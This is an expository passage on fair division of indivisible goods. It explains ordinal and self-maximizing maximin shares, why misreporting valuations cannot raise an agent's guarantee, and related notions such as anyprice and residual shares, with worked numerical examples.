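In a procedure for two agents and four goods, Amanatidis and colleagues similarly use rankings to determine the options and reported values to choose between them. The allocator is assumed to know both rankings already and asks the agents only for their values. If both agents have the same favourite, one of them gets either her best good or her second and third together, whichever she values more, and the other agent gets the rest.

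Not every reduced version of the MMS comes from a shorter list. Suppose two agents divide two goods and one of them values each good at 1. A partition of the two positions scores 1 if it separates the goods and 0 if it does not. The MMS is therefore 1, and no list can produce 3/4 of it. No list can produce the proportional share either. With two agents and a single good worth 1, that share is 1/2, while every partition scores 0.

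Even when shortening the list lowers the share, it may let the allocator satisfy all the agents at once and let a computer find the best partition quickly. The nested shares that Babaioff and Feige propose for any number of agents have both advantages.

### Two other meanings of "ordinal"

In fair division, a share is also called "ordinal" if the bundles an agent finds acceptable depend only on how she ranks whole bundles, not on the numerical values she gives them. *Ordinal Maximin Share Approximation for Goods* (2021) uses the word this way for guarantees such as the 1-out-of-d share, which is the MMS computed as if there were d agents, with d larger than the actual number.

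A fraction of the MMS fails this test. Suppose two agents are dividing three goods, which one values at 10, 8 and 3 and the other at 10, 7 and 4. Both rank all eight bundles, including the empty one, in the same order, and both have an MMS of 10. If the allocator promises each agent 3/4 of that, or 7.5, the middle good alone is acceptable to the agent who values it at 8 but not to the one who values it at 7. Under the full MMS, by contrast, the same bundles are acceptable to both agents.

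Every ordinal maximin share passes the test, because an agent can carry out all four steps by comparing bundles. She needs to rank the single goods, find the worst bundle in each split, and identify the best of those worst bundles. Her numerical values affect what she may receive only through these comparisons. But a ranking of bundles contains far more information than a ranking of goods. The two agents in the table rank the six goods in the same order, yet one prefers her third- and fourth-best goods together to her best good (6+4 against 9), while the other prefers the best good (20 against 9+8).

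"Ordinal" can also describe an allocation procedure instead of a share. In the "ordinal model" of Amanatidis and colleagues, agents rank the goods without giving numerical values. This makes the procedure simpler, suits agents who are reluctant to reveal their full valuations, and leaves less room for manipulation. Two of the researchers who named ordinal maximin shares later used the word this way too. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag, 2026) calls a procedure ordinal if it asks each agent only for a strict order of the goods.

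A procedure that uses only rankings can deliver the share of a single picking order by running that order, but it cannot deliver every ordinal maximin share. Suppose three agents submit the same ranking of six goods. If they all value the goods at 9, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 1, each agent's maximin share is 10, and the only split that gives everyone 10 is 9+1, 7+3 and 6+4. If they all value the goods at 20, 11, 9, 8, 7 and 5, each agent's maximin share is 20, and the only split that gives everyone 20 is 20, 11+9 and 8+7+5. The rankings are the same in both cases, so the procedure must divide the goods the same way, and in at least one case some agent gets less than her maximin share.

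## Why can no false report improve the guarantee of an ordinal maximin share?

Babaioff and Feige (*Mathematics of Operations Research*, 2025) prove that every ordinal maximin share is self-maximizing for agents with additive valuations. An agent may report any numbers, so they must show that for every false report, some bundle meets the share computed from that report but is worth no more to her than the share computed from her true values.

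This bundle must be acceptable under the false report v′ and worth at most s(v, n) under the true valuation v, as in the version of the definition that Akrami and colleagues use. A truthful report guarantees exactly s(v, n), because an ordinal maximin share is always the value of an actual bundle.

Let P be the partition on the list that scores best under the false report. Each part of P is a set of positions and defines two bundles, the goods in those positions in the reported ranking and the goods in those positions in the true ranking.

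- Every bundle that P makes from the reported ranking is acceptable, because the promised amount is the reported value of the worst of them.
- At least one bundle that P makes from the true ranking is truly worth no more than s(v, n), because P is on the list and s(v, n) is the best true score of any partition on the list.

The proof would be over if these facts concerned the same bundles. They do when the agent reports her ranking truthfully.

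### Lies that keep the true ranking

If the agent lies only about the numbers, P splits the goods the same way it would under a truthful report. The truly worst bundle in that split is acceptable and worth at most s(v, n), so the lie does not improve the guarantee.

Suppose the agent values six goods at 9, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 1, and the list contains the partition (1,6), (2,5), (3,4) and the partition (1), (2,3), (4,5,6). Her true scores for them are 10 and 8, so reporting truthfully guarantees her 10. If she instead reports 20, 11, 9, 8, 7 and 5, the scores become 17 and 20, and the second partition scores higher. Each of its bundles has a reported value of 20, so all three are acceptable, but their true values are 9, 13 and 8. The allocator may give her goods 4, 5 and 6, so her guarantee falls from 10 to 8.

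### Why a false ranking is harder to deal with

The six goods, from most to least valuable, are A, B, C, D, E and F. If the list contains only the round-robin partition (1,4), (2,5), (3,6), a truthful report gives the bundles A+D, B+E and C+F. These are worth 13, 10 and 7, so the share is 7.

The agent would like to pair her best goods with her worst ones, and she can do this by reversing the order of the last three in her report. She reports values of 22, 21 and 20 for A, B and C, and 3, 4 and 5 for D, E and F. Her reported ranking is then A, B, C, F, E, D, and the partition becomes A+F, B+E and C+D. Each bundle is truly worth 10 to her. If the allocator had to give her one of these bundles, the false report would raise her worst case from 7 to 10.

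But he may give her any bundle whose reported value meets the promised amount, which is the 23 she reported for C+D. She reported 25 for C+F, so he may give her that bundle, though its true value to her is 7. Reporting other numbers would not help her. The contract has to make C+D acceptable, and as long as she ranks F above D, her reported value for C+F is at least as high, so C+F is acceptable too.

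With these particular numbers, C+F is the worst acceptable bundle, so the lie leaves her guarantee at exactly 7.

### How to build the bad bundle

Babaioff and Feige give a recipe that finds a bundle like C+F for every false report. Start with the part of P whose bundle is worst when the goods stand in their true order. Let I be the set of positions in that part, written in increasing order as i₁, i₂, …, iₖ. Call the goods in these positions T in the true ranking and R in the reported ranking. From the two facts above,

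v(T) ≤ s(v, n) and v′(R) ≥ s(v′, n)

The new bundle S contains one good for each position in I:

1. Look at the top i₁ goods in the reported ranking and put the truly least valuable of them into S.
2. Look at the top i₂ goods in the reported ranking and add the truly least valuable one that is not yet in S.
3. Go on in the same way up to position iₖ.

A good is always available, because the reported top iᵣ contains at least r goods and the earlier steps have used only r − 1 of them. If the worst part is empty, S is empty too, and the promised amount is zero.

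In the round-robin example, the worst part is (3,6). The reported top three goods are A, B and C, and the recipe picks C because it is truly the least valuable of them. Position 6 allows any good, so the recipe next picks F, the least valuable good left, and S is C+F. The recipe generalizes the argument for the n-th best good. In that argument, the bundle that kept any false report from improving the guarantee was the truly worst of the reported top n goods, which is what the recipe picks for the single position n.

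S must be good according to the report but bad in truth. Restricting each choice to the top of the reported ranking makes S good according to the report, and choosing the truly worst good within that limit keeps its true value low. It remains to check that S meets both requirements.

**S is acceptable.** The good chosen for position iᵣ comes from the reported top iᵣ, so its reported value is at least that of the good in reported position iᵣ. Adding up these comparisons over all the positions in I gives

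v′(S) ≥ v′(R) ≥ s(v′, n)

### The counting step

The other inequality to prove is v(S) ≤ v(T). Comparing the goods one at a time again, in the order the recipe chose them, does not prove it, because the comparison can fail after the first good. By then the recipe may already have used up the worst goods. The first comparison does hold, because the truly worst of any i₁ goods cannot be better than the agent's i₁-th best good.

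When an agent picks goods for herself, we can check each pick separately. *Approximation Algorithms for Maximin Fair Division* (2017) describes a reduction by Bouveret and Lemaître that replaces a fair-division problem with one in which all agents rank the goods the same way, and each agent values the j-th good in the new problem as much as her own j-th best good in the original. A solution to the new problem gives each agent a set of positions, and in the original problem she can pick at the corresponding steps. The good she takes at step i is at least as good as her i-th best. In the construction of S, however, choosing a very bad good early may force a better one later, so we have to judge the bundle as a whole.

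Babaioff and Feige do this by counting how many highly ranked goods S can contain. They show that, for every r from 1 to k,

**S contains at most r − 1 of the agent's iᵣ − 1 truly best goods.**

They explain the first cases in detail and then state the general one. To prove it, fix r and call the iᵣ − 1 truly best goods the top group. If S contains none of them, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let the j-th choice be the last one from the top group.

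If j is less than r, then at most r − 1 choices fell in the group, as required.

Suppose instead that j is at least r. The recipe always takes the truly worst good available, and its j-th choice came from the top group, so S must already have contained every good in the reported top iⱼ that lies outside the group. There are at least iⱼ − (iᵣ − 1) such goods, since the group has only iᵣ − 1 members. Positions in I increase by at least one each time, so iⱼ is at least iᵣ + j − r, and there are therefore at least j − r + 1 such goods.

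The first j − 1 choices therefore included at least j − r + 1 goods from outside the top group, and so at most r − 2 from inside it. The j-th choice adds one more from the group and no later choice fell in it, so the total from the group is at most r − 1, as claimed.

Now sort the goods in S by true value, whatever order they entered in. The r-th best of them cannot be among the agent's iᵣ − 1 truly best goods, because S would then contain r goods from that group. It therefore stands in true position iᵣ or lower, and is worth no more than the good that T has in position iᵣ. Adding this up over all r gives v(S) ≤ v(T), and the proof is complete:

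G(v′; v) ≤ v(S) ≤ v(T) ≤ s(v, n) = G(v)

Counting goods near the top is a standard way to compare bundles when one knows an agent's ranking but not her values. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2013), in *Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences*, prove that three statements about an agent's bundles S and T are equivalent if her values are additive:

- However far down her ranking one goes, T contains at least as many of the goods seen so far as S does.
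- T is worth at least as much as S under every set of values that fits the ranking.
- Each good in S can be paired with a different good in T that she likes at least as much.

T compares with S in this way in the true ranking, and S compares with R in this way in the reported ranking. Once P and the part are fixed, the two rankings alone determine S, and both comparisons hold whatever numbers go with the rankings. This is why the agent in the round-robin example could not make her lie work by adjusting the numbers.

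### Moving the worst good to the top

The earlier picking order 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 gives the partition (1,6), (2,5), (3,4). Under the true ranking, the bundles are A+F, B+E and C+D, each worth 10, so a truthful report guarantees 10.

Suppose the agent reports 10 for F, which is really worth 1 to her, and tells the truth about the other goods. Her reported ranking is F, A, B, C, D, E, with values of 10, 9, 7, 6, 4 and 3. The partition is now F+E, A+D and B+C, each with a reported value of 13. The promised amount rises from 10 to 13, but F+E meets it and is really worth only 4 to her. No acceptable bundle is worth less to her, so the lie cuts her guarantee from 10 to 4.

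All three parts are equally bad under the truth, so the recipe can start from any of them.

| Part | True bundle T and its true value | Reported bundle R and its true value | Bundle S from the recipe | Reported value of S | True value of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,6) | A+F, 10 | F+E, 4 | F+E | 13 | 4 |
| (2,5) | B+E, 10 | A+D, 13 | F+D | 14 | 5 |
| (3,4) | C+D, 10 | B+C, 13 | F+C | 16 | 7 |

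For the part (2,5), the reported top two goods are F and A, and the recipe picks F first. The reported top five are F, A, B, C and D, and the recipe picks D second because it is the truly worst of these still unused. Comparing the goods in order of choice fails here, because D is worth 4 but E, the good in true position 5, is worth 3.

The count avoids this problem. For r = 1, S cannot contain any good truly ranked above position 2, and it does not contain A. For r = 2, S can contain at most one of the four goods truly ranked above position 5, and D is the only one it contains. Sorting pairs D with B (4 against 7) and F with E (1 against 3), so S is worth less than T.

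The bundle (1,6) is enough to show that this lie fails. An agent can often make every bundle in the reported split a good one, as in the round-robin example, but the recipe works in both cases.

### Where the proof uses additivity

The recipe compares goods one by one. Because values are additive, if each good in one bundle can be paired with a better good in another, the second bundle has the higher total value.

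This step also works for valuations that are not additive, as long as they are what *Ordinal Maximin Share Approximation for Goods* calls responsive, meaning that adding a good to a bundle or replacing one of its goods with a better one never makes the bundle worse. Suppose an agent ranks four goods w, x, y and z from worst to best. With a responsive valuation, she may prefer x and y together to z alone, but prefer w and z together to w, x and y. This is impossible with an additive valuation, because adding w raises the value of both bundles by the same amount. The proof never adds a good to both sides of a comparison, so it applies unchanged to responsive valuations.

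This result does not carry over to goods that are worth more in combination. Suppose two agents divide a pair of black shoes and a pair of brown shoes. One agent values the single shoes at 4 (black left), 3 (black right), 2 (brown left) and 1 (brown right), and each complete pair is worth an extra 10 to her. Agents rank the single shoes, and the list allows only two bundles, one with the shoes ranked first and fourth and the other with the shoes ranked second and third. If she reports truthfully, the bundles are black left with brown right and black right with brown left. Both are worth 5 to her, so a truthful report guarantees her 5. If she instead ranks black left first and black right last, the bundles are the two complete pairs, worth 17 and 13, so the false report guarantees her 13.

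If she instead reports 4 for black left, 3 for brown left, 2 for brown right and 1 for black right, keeping the extra 10 for each pair, the same partition puts the two black shoes together and the two brown shoes together. Each pair has a reported value of 15, and no bundle without a complete pair reaches that amount. The worst she can get is the brown pair, truly worth 13, so the lie raises her guarantee from 5 to 13.

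For the part (1,4), the recipe would choose black left and brown right. Compared shoe by shoe, this bundle is at least as good in the report as the black pair. But the shoes do not match, so their reported value together is only 6 and the allocator cannot use the bundle. Picking-order shares can be extended to valuations like this one, but the definition is then based on what an agent can secure by picking, not on a ranking of single goods.

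### Ties and the choice of list

The proof still holds when goods are tied in value, because it needs only one correct ranking for each valuation, and either order of two equally valuable goods is correct. If two goods are tied for least valuable under the true valuation, the recipe takes the one placed lower in the chosen true ranking. The counting argument still holds because it is about positions.

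An agent might report the same value for every good, such as 5 for each of the six goods under the partition (1,6), (2,5), (3,4). The promised amount is then 10, so every pair is acceptable, including E+F, which is truly worth 4. Any ranking fits this report, including her true one, so she cannot gain, by the same argument as for lies that keep the ranking.

The proof relies on the list only for the fact that P, which won under the false report, was also available under the truthful one. It holds however many partitions the list contains, however large their parts are, and whether or not the allocator could give everyone at least the resulting share at once. The designer can therefore choose the list for other reasons, such as making the share easy to compute, without rechecking the incentives.

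The list must not depend on the reported values, though. Suppose a rule uses the partition (1,6), (2,5), (3,4) unless the best good makes up more than half the reported total, in which case it uses (1), (2,3), (4,5,6). If an agent truthfully reports values of 20, 11, 9, 8, 7 and 5, the rule uses the first partition, which guarantees her 17. If she instead reports 50 for her best good, the rule uses the second partition. The promised amount is then 20, and every acceptable bundle is truly worth at least 20 to her. An ordinal maximin share with both partitions on its list would have guaranteed her 20 if she reported truthfully.

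The argument for the maximin share needs neither the recipe nor the count, because the share's list contains every partition. In the round-robin example, the lie produced the bundles A+F, B+E and C+D, each truly worth 10. Under the maximin share, that split would have been available without lying, so her truthful guarantee would already have been 10. The round-robin list does not allow it, because in her true ranking it is the partition (1,6), (2,5), (3,4). Babaioff and Feige therefore had to look outside the reported split for a bundle that the allocator could use against her.

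## Must a self-maximizing share be ordinal?

A self-maximizing share need not be ordinal. With two agents, the proportional share is self-maximizing even though no list of partitions can produce it. An allocator cannot always deliver that share, but some other non-ordinal self-maximizing shares are feasible. Several of them also work for goods that are worth more in combination, where a rule based on the ranking of single goods does not work.

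### Choosing from a fixed menu

The argument for the maximin share (MMS) extends well beyond splits of the goods. Suppose the designer of a share writes a menu, and each option on the menu is a set of bundles. An agent scores an option by its worst bundle, and her share is the highest score:

s(v, n) = the maximum, over all options O on the menu, of min { v(S) : S in O }

The menu may depend on the number of goods and agents, but not on the reported values. If an agent with true valuation v reports v′, some option O′ scores best under v′. Every bundle in O′ has a reported value of at least s(v′, n), so the allocator may give her any of them. But O′ is also on the menu when she reports v, so its worst bundle has a true value of at most s(v, n), and lying cannot improve her guarantee.

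For the MMS, the options are the splits of the goods into n bundles. In general, an option may contain any number of bundles, and the bundles may overlap. A partition of rank positions is not an option, because the bundles it defines depend on the reported ranking.

Every self-maximizing share can be described by a menu of this kind. Each possible report makes certain bundles acceptable, and that set of bundles is one option on the menu. An agent can choose any option through her report. Self-maximization means that reporting truthfully gets her the option whose worst bundle she values most, so her guarantee is the highest score on the menu.

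### Picking orders for goods that belong together

Babaioff and Feige define picking-order shares for arbitrary valuations through a game, played for a given picking order and a given place in it. The agent picks at the steps that belong to her place, and an adversary who wants to minimize the value of her bundle picks at all the others. A strategy specifies what the agent takes in every situation, and its value is that of the worst bundle the adversary can leave her with. The value of a place is the value of its best strategy, and the share is the lowest value of any place in the order.

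The two pairs of shoes show how this helps. The agent values the black left shoe at 4, the black right at 3, the brown left at 2 and the brown right at 1, plus an extra 10 for each complete pair. Under a rule based on the ranking of single shoes, she could raise her guarantee from 5 to 13 by lying.

Under the picking order 1, 2, 2, 1, the player in second place picks twice in a row after one shoe has gone, so she can always complete a pair and get at least 13. In first place, the adversary answers her first pick by taking its partner, and the best she can secure is 5, for instance from the black left shoe and the brown right one. Her share is therefore 5. The lie that worked before was to report 4 for black left, 3 for brown left, 2 for brown right and 1 for black right. Under that report her share is only 6, because the adversary can still break up any pair she starts. Black left and brown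 right together meet that share but are truly worth 5, so the lie guarantees her no more than 5.

The general proof follows the menu argument. Suppose the agent is in the place that is worst for her under her true valuation v, and uses the strategy that would be best there if her report v′ were true. Under v′, every bundle this strategy can lead to is worth at least the share computed from v′, so all of them are acceptable. The same strategy was available under v, so its worst bundle under v is worth no more to her than her truthful share.

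These shares are feasible for any valuations, because the allocator can run the picking order and let each agent play her best strategy, though that strategy can be hard to find when values are not additive. With additive values, the game gives a second proof for ordinal maximin shares with longer lists when applied to the picking order that corresponds to the partition chosen under the false report.

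### Repairing any feasible share

Babaioff and Feige also prove that, for any class of valuations and any feasible share s, there is a feasible and self-maximizing share s′ that is never lower than s. They build the menu from an allocation algorithm.

Because s is feasible, some algorithm A always gives every agent at least her share. If A uses random choices, fix them in advance. The construction then has three steps:

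1. For each valuation w, collect every bundle that A might give to an agent who reports w, whatever the other agents report.
2. Put valuations with the same collection into one class. Each class is an option on the menu.
3. Let an agent with valuation v score every class by the lowest value, according to v, of any bundle in its collection. Her new share s′(v, n) is the highest score.

An agent's own class scores at least s(v, n), because A never gives her less than that when she reports v. So s′ is never below s. The share s′ is feasible because the allocator can replace each agent's report with a valuation from her favourite class and run A on the new reports, which gives each agent a bundle from her favourite collection. It is self-maximizing because A alone determines the menu.

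The repaired share takes an agent's true values and applies whichever report would give her the best guarantee. The earlier rule, which switched partitions when the best good made up more than half the reported total, is feasible, but an agent whose best good was worth 20 could raise her guarantee from 17 to 20 by reporting 50 for it. Under the repaired share, she reports 20 and the allocator treats her as if she had reported 50, or something equally good for her. Her share is now 20, and it cannot be higher because 20 is her MMS and no feasible share exceeds the MMS. The revelation principle in economics uses a similar device.

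With two agents, the repair can raise the guarantee from a fraction of the MMS to the full MMS. Suppose the original promise is 3/4 of the MMS, and the allocator fulfils it by cut-and-choose, with the cutter using her best split. Every report's collection contains both halves of some split, so no class can score above the agent's MMS, and her own class scores exactly that much. The low promise did no harm here because the algorithm already guaranteed more.

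The drawback is computation. Six goods form 64 bundles, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible collections of bundles, about 18 quintillion. With m goods, there can be up to 2 to the power 2ᵐ classes. Even when A itself is fast, the allocator has to know which bundles A could give an agent with a given report, over all possible reports by the others. Babaioff and Feige leave open whether a fast version exists for additive valuations.

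A less obvious weakness of the construction is that the new promise can depend on which good is which. If the original promise is nothing and A always gives a painting to one agent and a clock and a vase to the other, the repaired share is the smaller of the painting's value and the combined value of the clock and vase. An agent who values the painting at 5, the clock at 3 and the vase at 2 is promised 5. If she swaps her values for the painting and the clock, she is promised only 3. Babaioff and Feige's own definition of a share rules out this dependence, but they do not check for it in their proof.

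### Claims based on prices

Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2021), in *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements*, proposed a share that starts from an imaginary market. Each agent has an entitlement b, which is the fraction of the goods she has a right to. With n equal claims, b is 1/n. An adversary puts non-negative prices on the goods, which must add up to 1, and the agent spends a budget of b on the best bundle she can afford. Her anyprice share is what she can be sure of whatever the prices:

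APS(v, b) = the minimum, over all prices p, of max { v(S) : p(S) ≤ b }

where p(S) is the total price of the bundle S.

Babaioff and Feige show that this share is self-maximizing. At the prices that are worst for the agent's true valuation v, she would buy some bundle T if her false report v′ were true. T is acceptable under that report, because an agent with valuation v′ can afford a bundle worth at least APS(v′, b) to her at any prices. But the best bundle she can afford at these prices is truly worth APS(v, b) to her, so T is truly worth at most that.

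The truncated proportional share (TPS) lacks this protection. In the earlier example with three agents and goods worth 5, 4, 4 and 2, the false report of 4, 4, 4 and 3 gives the agent the option "any two goods", whose worst bundle is worth 6 to her. The TPS calculation does not ensure that an honest report guarantees her as much.

The anyprice share rules out that option, because nobody with a budget of 1/3 can afford two goods when every good costs 1/4. The honest agent's anyprice share is 4, because an adversary can charge 0.34 for the best good and 0.22 for each of the others, and she can then afford only one good worth 4. If she reports 4, 4, 4 and 3, her share is still 4, and the allocator may still give her a single good truly worth 4.

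Babaioff, Ezra and Feige give an equivalent definition of the anyprice share that shows the menu directly. An option is a set of bundles with weights that add up to 1, where the bundles containing any given good have a total weight of at most b. The agent again picks the option whose worst bundle she values most, and she never needs more than m bundles. With n equal claims, any split into n bundles is an option, with a weight of 1/n on each bundle, so the anyprice share is at least the MMS.

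The anyprice share can be higher than the MMS, because its bundles may overlap. Suppose three agents divide 15 goods, one for each pair of numbers from 1 to 6. For each number, the five goods that carry it form a bundle, so there are six bundles and each good lies in exactly two. Suppose also that an agent values each bundle at 40, which makes the total value 120. At any prices totaling 1, the six bundles together cost 2, so at least one costs no more than 1/3. Her anyprice share is therefore at least 40. Her MMS is 40 only if she can split the goods into three bundles worth exactly 40 each. No two of the six bundles can be part of the same split, since any two share a good. For almost all values that meet these conditions, no other bundle is worth exactly 40, so her MMS is below 40.

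The anyprice share is not ordinal, because it can exceed the MMS and an ordinal maximin share never does. It is also not feasible for three or more agents with equal entitlements. However, Babaioff and Feige credit the 2021 work with proving that, for additive values, some allocation always gives every agent at least 3/5 of her anyprice share. Ezra and Garbuz (2026), in *Fair Share Allocations for Almost All Agents*, show that every agent can get her full anyprice share if the entitlements add up to at most 1 − ε and each is at most of order ε²/log(1/ε).

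### What remains after others have taken their bundles

*The Residual Maximin Share* (Feige 2025) describes a share that is feasible and self-maximizing for all monotone valuations, under which adding a good never makes a bundle worse. This share adds a condition to the MMS. It is the highest value t such that, whenever others take up to n − 1 bundles that are each worth less than t to the agent, she can split the remaining goods into bundles worth at least t each, one for every agent still without a bundle.

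For three agents and goods worth 9, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 1, the MMS is 10 but the residual share is 9. An amount of 10 fails because one agent could take the goods worth 4, 3 and 1, which total 8, and any split of the remaining three goods between the other two agents gives one of them at most 9. An amount of 9 passes. If one agent takes a bundle worth less than 9, the good worth 9 remains for one of the others, and the rest of the goods, worth at least 13, remain for the other. If two agents take such bundles, goods worth at least 14 remain for the third.

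With three agents, the extra condition resolves the case in which cut-and-choose fails. One agent cuts the goods into three bundles that all meet her share. Each chooser finds at least one of them acceptable, because if two fall short of her share, the third must meet it. If the choosers can take different acceptable bundles, the cutter takes the one left. Otherwise, both choosers accept only the same bundle. The cutter then takes one of the other two, which both choosers value at less than their shares. By definition, each chooser can still split the remaining goods into two bundles that meet her share, so one cuts and the other chooses. Feige notes that earlier work had used the same idea in special cases, and his proof covers any number of agents.

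Lying cannot raise an agent's guarantee. Suppose a false report v′ guaranteed her some amount g above her truthful share. A bundle is acceptable under v′ if v′ values it at no less than the share computed from v′, so every acceptable bundle must truly be worth at least g to her. If we remove any k bundles truly worth less than g, none of them is acceptable, and by the definition of the share, the remaining goods can be split into n − k bundles that are. Each of these is truly worth at least g, so g passes the test under her true valuation. This contradicts the fact that her truthful share is the highest amount that passes.

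The residual share is not ordinal, even for additive values. Suppose an agent values six goods at 13, 12, 11, 9, 8 and 7. Her residual share is 20, equal to her MMS, and the only way to split the goods into three bundles worth 20 each is 13+7, 12+8 and 11+9. Any list that produced this share would therefore have to contain the partition (1,6), (2,5), (3,4). But that partition would give 10 to an agent with values 9, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 1, and her residual share is only 9.

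Feige proves that for additive values the residual share is at least 2/3 of the MMS. The exact bound is slightly better, at 2n/(3n − 1) for an odd number of agents and (2n − 2)/(3n − 4) for an even number, which gives 3/4 for three or four agents. The residual share is also never below the minimum EFX share, which can fall when an agent's value for a good rises.

Outside additive valuations, the guarantee can be weak. Suppose ten agents divide 100 goods that come in ten types, with ten goods of each type, and a bundle is worth the number of different types in it. An agent can make ten bundles worth 10 each, so her MMS is 10. If her residual share were above 1, others could take nine whole types, each worth 1 to her, and leave her with the tenth, also worth 1. Her residual share is therefore a tenth of her MMS. Feige compares this with a known result for submodular valuations, under which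 a good adds less to a larger bundle. For these valuations, some allocation always gives everyone 10/27 of her MMS. Computing the residual share is also NP-hard, even for two agents with additive values, because in that case it equals the MMS.

### When claims are unequal

The definition of a self-maximizing share changes little when agents have different entitlements. An agent's entitlement replaces 1/n, and she can misreport her values but not her entitlement. In *Share-Based Fairness for Arbitrary Entitlements*, Babaioff and Feige give the example of inheritance, where a grandchild may have a smaller claim than her aunts and uncles.

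They address the problem that each agent may argue for whichever feasible share favours her. For additive values, they construct a feasible share that gives every agent at least half of what any feasible share would guarantee her, and prove that no feasible share can improve on one half. Their proof that one half is optimal uses only what they call nice shares, which are self-maximizing and do not depend on the names of the goods.

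The conflict arises, for example, when three agents with entitlements of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 divide four identical goods. One nice share guarantees every agent with an entitlement above 1/3 her MMS for two agents, and guarantees the others nothing. It is feasible because at most two agents can have such large entitlements, and they can cut and choose. Under this share, the first two agents can claim two goods each. Another nice share guarantees the third-best good to every agent with an entitlement above 1/4, and there are at most three such agents. The third agent can use it to claim one good. The three claims total five goods, but there are only four, so either the third agent gets nothing or one of the others gets at most half her claim.

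For smaller entitlements, the MMS is no longer feasible, so Babaioff and Feige tailor a share to one valuation v and one entitlement b. Let k be the largest whole number of agents who could all have entitlement b. No feasible share can guarantee an agent with this valuation and entitlement more than her MMS for k agents, because there might be k agents identical to her. The tailored share guarantees her exactly that much. Babaioff and Feige explain it using a committee of at most k representatives, each of whom receives one bundle from a split that is best for v. An agent can send one representative for each slice of her entitlement just larger than 1/(k + 1).

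The committee divides numbered coupons instead of goods to keep this share independent of names. The holder of coupon 3 makes the third pick, so she values the coupon at least as much as her third-best good. The tailored share is then self-maximizing by the same argument as for picking-order shares.

The same work also considers lotteries, with agents who judge a promise by its expected value. For additive values, the proportional share is then self-maximizing, although it is not when three or more agents judge by the worst bundle. Whatever an agent with entitlement b reports, the allocator may give her each good with probability b. That lottery is worth exactly her true proportional share, so no report can guarantee her more.

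## How large a self-maximizing share can be promised to everyone?

A share can protect honest agents and still be worth very little to them. One example is the n-th best good when there are many goods. The maximin share (MMS) is the upper limit, because n agents with the same valuation could not all receive more than their MMS. With three or more agents, an allocator cannot always give everyone their MMS, so one who wants to keep every contract has to promise less. How much less depends mainly on whether the share must be quick to compute.

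### Why no share is best for every agent

Babaioff and Feige say that one share dominates another if it is at least as high for every valuation and every number of agents. Whenever the MMS is feasible, it dominates all other feasible shares. The MMS is feasible for two agents, and for any number of agents who can each use only one good. In the second case, an agent's MMS is the value of their n-th best good, and the allocator can give every agent at least that much by letting them pick in turn.

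With three or more agents and additive valuations, no feasible share dominates all the others. A proof uses the earlier grid of nine goods, in which all three agents have an MMS of 40 but no allocation gives all of them 40. For each agent, there is a feasible share that equals the MMS for her exact valuation and zero for any other. A share that dominated all three of these would have to guarantee every agent in the grid 40, so it would not be feasible.

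Babaioff and Feige find this proof unsatisfying because the three shares are so artificial. They therefore ask only for a feasible share that dominates every share that is both feasible and self-maximizing. Their Theorem 1 states that no such share exists. Its proof uses picking orders, whose shares are always feasible and self-maximizing. Every additive valuation has a picking order whose share equals its MMS, and the three agents in the grid each have a different one. They all rank the nine goods in the same order, so each agent's split into 40, 40 and 40 translates directly into positions.

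| Picking order | Partition of positions | Row agent's share | Column agent's share | Third agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 1, 3, 1, 2 | (1,6,8), (2,4,9), (3,5,7) | 40 | 39 | 39 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3, 1, 2, 2, 3, 1 | (1,5,9), (2,6,7), (3,4,8) | 39 | 40 | 39 |
| 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 3 | (1,4), (2,5,8), (3,6,7,9) | 39 | 39 | 40 |

An allocator can honour any one of these rows. A share that dominated all three would have to give every agent 40, the highest number in her column. No allocation does that, so more computing power would not help. The counterexamples of Kurokawa and colleagues show the same for more than three agents.

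Designing a feasible share therefore means favouring some valuations over others. Babaioff and Feige measure the loss by a factor ρ and look for a share that is always at least ρ times every other feasible share. They show that a share meets this standard exactly when it is always at least ρ times the MMS. A share that is at least ρ times the MMS is also at least ρ times every feasible share, because no feasible share exceeds the MMS. Conversely, a share that is at least ρ times every picking-order share must be at least ρ times the MMS, because for each valuation some picking-order share reaches the MMS. A share's lowest possible fraction of the MMS is therefore a reasonable measure of its size.

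### Two agents: almost the whole maximin share

With two agents, every ordinal maximin share is feasible, whatever partitions are on its list. Cut-and-choose gives both agents their shares if the cutter uses her best partition from the list. The chooser gets at least half her total value, and her share, like her MMS, is at most half.

Two agents can therefore each be promised the full MMS, and the only obstacle is computing it. This is NP-hard even for two agents, because it requires dividing a set of numbers into two groups with sums as equal as possible. Fast methods can get within any chosen percentage of the best division, but Babaioff and Feige note that the known ones do not appear to give a self-maximizing share, so they instead build a list of partitions short enough to search that still contains one close to the best.

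Suppose the share should be at least 1 − ε times the MMS. Let k be 3/(2ε), rounded up. The list contains every partition that a designer can form in two steps:

1. Divide the top k positions between the two bundles in any way.
2. Choose a cutting point in the rest of the ranking. All positions below it go to one bundle and all positions above it to the other.

For ε = 0.1, k is 15. With 100 goods, there are 2¹⁵ ways to divide the top positions and 86 cutting points, so the list has at most about 2.8 million partitions, compared with about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to split 100 goods in two.

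This short list is enough because the agent can keep her best split's division of the top k goods and adjust only how the smaller goods are divided. If the top goods in one bundle are worth more than half the total, she does best by putting all the smaller goods in the other bundle, and the list contains that split. Otherwise, she can move the cutting point until the bundles differ by at most the value of one small good. A good outside the top k is worth at most V/(k + 1), where V is the total value, because at least k other goods are worth at least as much. The worse bundle therefore falls short of V/2 by at most V/(2(k + 1)).

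This shortfall is small compared with the MMS, which is at least V/3 unless a single good is worth more than two thirds of the total. In that case, the best split puts that good in a bundle by itself, which is also on the list. For k = 15, the agent loses at most V/32, less than a tenth of V/3.

The share is self-maximizing because it is an ordinal maximin share, and it is feasible for two agents. However, the list grows exponentially with 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, k is 150, and no computer could try all 2¹⁵⁰ divisions of the top positions.

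A similar list gives a close approximation for any fixed number of agents, but with three or more agents the share is not feasible. When there are few goods and ε is at most 1/4, the list contains every partition, so the share equals the MMS. In the nine-good grid, the share would again be 40 for each of the three agents.

### Nested shares

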